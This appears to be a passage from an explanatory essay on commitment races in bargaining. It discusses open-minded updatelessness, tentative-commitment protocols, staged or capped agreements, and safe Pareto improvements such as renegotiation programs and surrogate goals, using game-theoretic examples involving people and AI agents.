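
An agent that commits early may also discover a possibility it had never considered. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) ask in *Open-minded updatelessness* what the agent should do then. A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan, while an open-minded agent works out what it should have believed at the start had it known of the possibility, and switches to the policy that would have been best given those beliefs.

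Their example is a game of Chicken in which a rival moves first but can perfectly predict how Alice will respond. A normal rival goes straight if it predicts that Alice will then swerve, and swerves otherwise. An unresponsive rival goes straight whatever Alice's policy is. The table shows Alice's payoffs.

| Alice's policy | Normal rival | Unresponsive rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Always go straight** | 0 | −10 |
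| **Swerve if the rival goes straight** | −1 | −1 |

If the chance of an unresponsive rival is p, always going straight yields −10p on average and being willing to swerve yields −1, so Alice should be willing to swerve once p is above 1/10. The threshold is higher when failing to agree does less harm. Suppose Ruth can insist on half of a pie or accept a fifth, and gets nothing if the negotiation fails. She should insist unless the chance of an unresponsive rival is above 60%.

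Suppose Alice has never considered that a rival might be unresponsive. She plans to go straight, expecting her rival to swerve, but the rival goes straight too, and she realises what she overlooked. If she concludes that she should have given unresponsive rivals an even chance from the start, her plan was worth −5 and she should swerve. If she concludes that the chance was only one in 20, her plan was worth −0.5, which is better than the −1 from swerving, so she keeps to it. A normal rival can predict that she will keep to it, and so swerves. Alice can therefore be willing to revise her plan without losing leverage, as long as the possibility she overlooked was remote.

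If the possibility of an unresponsive rival wasn't remote, a normal rival can exploit Alice by going straight. This makes her aware of unresponsive rivals, and she swerves. She gets −1 against a rival that would have swerved if she had been closed-minded.

Alice could avoid this by refusing to revise her plan whenever doing so would make her exploitable. She would then go straight against every rival, and at even odds she would average −5. Macé and colleagues think this gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. They prefer the version of Alice that sometimes gets exploited, who is better off by her own revised beliefs.

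The outcome depends heavily on how she forms those beliefs. If she gives even odds to any new possibility, a rival can push her past the 10% threshold just by giving her something new to think about. Estimates of how often unresponsive rivals actually occur would be harder to manipulate. Macé and colleagues suggest that she consider what evolutionary processes might have shaped her rivals, though an AI that had met few others would have little evidence to draw on.

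They leave open whether agents should be open-minded about their values as well as their beliefs. An open-minded Paul who came to appreciate the woodland would ask what he should have wanted at the start if he had known about it. To answer, he would first have to decide whether his later opinions should count, whereas a question of belief, such as how common stubborn rivals are, at least has a factual answer.

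Macé and colleagues also list reasons why an open-minded agent might want to become closed-minded. Open-mindedness may take more computation, lead the agent to beliefs or preferences that it doesn't currently endorse, and make the agent harder for others to predict, which would weaken its leverage. Paul's 70% contract is easy to understand, but it would be much harder to use against Ruth if it had an exception in case he thinks of something that should have changed his mind.

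### Time to withdraw

A bargainer could also make a commitment that includes a chance to withdraw. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, describes a case where this might help. Two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, and each can verify the other's commitment only after a delay. Both commitments may be in place before either AI sees that the demands conflict.

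Each AI could instead demand 60% unless it found that the other had made an incompatible commitment. But DiGiovanni warns that the AIs might reject this exception, because an agent known to back down invites higher demands. If the other AI could see the exception, it might demand 90%.

An agent that looks before it commits has the same problem. DiGiovanni, in *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026), imagines a bargainer who could read the other side's program on a server before choosing their own. Reading it would help them avoid a clash, but the program might demand more from anyone who had read it, since people who look first are probably planning to adapt. The bargainer may then prefer to choose without looking and accept the risk of a clash.

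The proposed boomerang protocol aims to make backing down safer. It needs a shared system for making commitments, such as a blockchain or an international body, that records when each one appeared. Every commitment is tentative for a fixed period. Before the period ends, the agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, which it reveals afterwards. An agent that committed later can make its decision depend on that of an agent that committed earlier, but not the other way round.

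Suppose two drivers are heading toward each other. If both go straight, they crash and lose 100 each. If only one swerves, that driver loses 20 and the other gains 10. Driver A commits to going straight, and a second later B does the same without having seen A's commitment. Normally they would crash. Under the protocol, B can submit a decision to withdraw its commitment if A doesn't withdraw. If A keeps its commitment, B loses 20 instead of 100. If A withdraws, B goes straight and gains 10, the same as if it had refused to withdraw. B therefore gains nothing by refusing, because A can't see B's decision in time to be influenced by it.

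That reasoning fails if A can predict the decision anyway, for instance from B's code or B's reputation for never withdrawing. B could also announce a decision publicly and pay a trusted intermediary to seal it, making the announcement believable before the deadline. An agent that didn't want a tentative commitment could make a binding one outside the system. According to the proposal, getting everyone to use the system would be the hardest part.

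An additional rule lets A's decision depend on a later offer from B, if both agree. B could offer to have both cars stop, declare A the winner and pay A 1. A would then get 11 and B would lose only 1, so both would be better off than if B had swerved.

The protocol makes collisions less likely, but the leverage still goes to whoever commits first. It aims for a single race at the beginning and none afterwards. How much it helps an agent with unfinished values depends on the length of the tentative period. A minute wouldn't help Paul, but in a year he might turn against cattle and withdraw, having kept his place at the front of the queue until then. A year's delay would also hurt anyone who needed the land sooner.

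### Committing for a while, or committing only a little

In Forethought's essay on early agreements, Fin Moorhouse suggests dividing an agreement into stages. For example, the United States and China might share only the resources they expect to be useful within 20 years, and promise to negotiate over the rest near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the countries signing it didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be to them. Moorhouse thinks this may have made the treaty possible.

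Staging has two drawbacks. If one country is much stronger when they renegotiate, it will want better terms, and the two will lose much of what they could have gained from a longer deal made while they were uncertain. And if both know the deal will expire soon, they may race for the stronger position, which could make the original deal break down.

An early committer's payoff depends heavily on which part of the commitment expires. Suppose Paul's retained value is 0.6 and he uses a fifth of his land before he finishes reflecting. If his contract gives him 70% of the estate permanently, but he leaves the other four fifths of his land alone until he has made up his mind, his overall retained value rises to 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.92. His share is then worth 0.64, compared with 0.42 if he turned it all into pasture at once. If his claim to 70% also expired when he finished reflecting, and the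 heirs then split the rest of the estate evenly, he would get 0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.48, slightly less than the 0.5 he would have got by waiting and splitting the estate evenly.

So Paul does best by fixing his share of the land now and deciding later how to use it. This works because his leverage comes from a contract. If it came from Ruth's belief that he could never be happy without a huge ranch, leaving most of the land wild would give her a reason to doubt him.

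Moorhouse also suggests that the parties could agree to cancel a deal if a future AI model, chosen in advance, judged that the deal had been unwise given what people could have known when they made it. To judge well, the model would have to distinguish deals that were poorly reasoned from deals that were merely unlucky. Courts already release people from contracts made under duress or by mistake, but only in fairly extreme cases.

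This gives more protection to people who concede too much than to people who demand too much. If there were a one in five chance that a later judge would cancel Paul's deal with Ruth and divide the land evenly, his expected share would fall from 70% to 66%, so he has little reason to accept such a clause unless Ruth insists on it. Moorhouse admits that an optional clause also does nothing for people too careless to ask for one.

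Moorhouse thinks a cap might be more robust. If nobody could stake more than about 10% of their eventual claim on future resources, even a terrible decision would leave them with the other 90%.

A cap on early demands limits the damage they can do but does little to reduce the incentive to commit. Suppose the rivals in the pie game could make early demands on only a tenth of the pie, and would split the rest evenly after reflecting. A committer's possible gain, the loss from unreflected values and the loss from breakdown would all be a tenth as large. Whether to commit depends on how these compare, so the answer would be the same. The cap would discourage commitment only if a clash did a fixed amount of harm, as in a war that was equally destructive however little was at stake.

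### Making breakdown less harmful

Agents could change what happens when their commitments clash, rather than when or how firmly they commit. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) asked whether people who send representatives to bargain for them could give instructions guaranteed to leave everyone at least as well off as telling the representatives to do their best. Such a change is called a safe Pareto improvement, and it leaves all the agents at least as well off as before, whatever their original strategies were.

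*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* gives the example of two parties that would otherwise go to war over some territory. They could instead hold a lottery that gives each party the same chance of winning as the war would. If the territory is worth 1, A would win the war 70% of the time, and the war would destroy 40% of the territory's value, then fighting is worth 0.42 to A and 0.18 to B. The lottery is worth 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B. Neither party has to agree that a 70% chance for A is fair.

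The agents can also write such an arrangement into the programs that bargain for them. In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, two agents, A and B, negotiate over the values of a powerful successor AI. A demands half the influence over those values. B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Because the demands are incompatible, B sets off the device.

Each agent could replace its program with a "renegotiation program". If the other side hasn't done the same, the new program behaves like the old one. If both have, A still demands 50% and B still demands 80%. Because these demands are incompatible, both programs then propose that each side try to take over without using doomsday devices. Since the proposals match, the two sides fight without these devices, which both prefer to a fight with them.

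Neither agent has lowered its demand, so neither has given up any bargaining power. This makes the arrangement easier to accept than a compromise, but also limits what the arrangement can do. It wouldn't have helped Ruth against Paul, because she signed for 30% and no conflict occurred. It also doesn't make anyone's values wiser. If both agents in DiGiovanni's example had fixed their values too early, the winner of the takeover would still impose values that it might have rejected on reflection.

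### Why a softer landing can backfire

Rivals in the pie game commit more often when a clash is less harmful. Suppose both rivals have a retained value of 0.9 and can demand 0.8, and each originally loses 1 in a clash. The table compares this with two milder outcomes. For each, it shows the rivals' average payoff if both kept committing as often as before, and their average payoff in the randomised equilibrium after they adjust.

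| What each gets after a clash | Average payoff if behaviour stays the same | How often each commits after adjusting | Average payoff after adjusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loss of 1 | 0.45 | 15% | 0.45 |
| Nothing | 0.48 | 52% | 0.34 |
| 0.2 of the pie | 0.48 | 92% | 0.23 |

Softening the clash helps both rivals slightly if they don't change their behaviour, but if they do, it leaves them much worse off than keeping the threat of disaster would. The last row is the most worrying because it resembles the best guarantee researchers have found so far. According to *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, sufficiently transparent agents can have individual reasons to adopt programs that guarantee each of them at least its least preferred peaceful deal. When both sides demand 0.8, that deal is worth 0.2 to each side. An agent with this guarantee does no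 worse by clashing than by giving in, apart from what it loses by fixing its values early.

DiGiovanni recognises the danger and compares it to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. Agents will agree to a safe Pareto improvement only if it doesn't encourage the other side to demand more, and the agenda discusses two ways to define this condition. Under "participation independence", an agent makes the same demand as it would have made if the other side hadn't taken part. Under "foreknowledge independence", it makes the same demand as it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part. Suppose an agent would demand 60% whether or not its rival took part, but chose 60% rather than 50% only because it expected the rival to take part. This agent would satisfy participation independence but not foreknowledge independence.

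The rivals in the table do the same thing. Their demands don't depend on whether the other side takes part, but they commit more often because they expect milder consequences. Some researchers consider foreknowledge independence important, though DiGiovanni finds the precise argument for it unclear. One argument, suggested by the pie game, is that without it both sides can end up worse off than if the arrangement had never existed. But foreknowledge independence would be hard to enforce, because each side would have to prove what it would have demanded with different expectations.

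A more recent post, listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, gives other reasons to refuse. An agent might opt out to signal aggressiveness, or the two sides might insist on different safe Pareto improvements, such as lotteries with different odds. In the paper on program games, each agent offers a set of fallbacks, none of which gives the other side more than it would have got by conceding completely. This helps them find one they both accept. But the result depends on assumptions about the agents' beliefs, and on each agent being able to verify how the other's program would have behaved in other circumstances. DiGiovanni also thinks one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking, because it offers a fallback unconditionally and so can be exploited.

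DiGiovanni still expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default. The worry is that they or their developers will first make a hasty commitment that rules this out. The agenda therefore proposes testing whether current models endorse such commitments, doing further theoretical work, and preparing to hand some of the research to AI. By the summer of 2026, the group had published a brief report on its first tests, but the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* says very limited capacity was holding back progress.

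Timing could matter even for these methods. One of them, a surrogate goal, gives an agent's successor something extra to care about so that others will threaten that instead. Suppose Ruth fears that Paul will threaten to burn the woodland. She could hire a negotiator who cares slightly more about an old barn that means nothing to her. Paul would threaten the barn if it was a little cheaper to burn and the negotiator would give in just as readily as to a threat against the woodland. The woodland would then survive if the talks failed.

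According to DiGiovanni's agenda, surrogate goals arguably work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. A negotiator who already cares about the barn has something to lose by provoking Paul, which is a reason to keep Ruth's demand modest. If Ruth sets the demand herself, knowing that Paul will burn only the barn, she may ask for too much. She would therefore have to settle the negotiator's goal early, but she could keep thinking about the forest and the hospital for as long as she liked.
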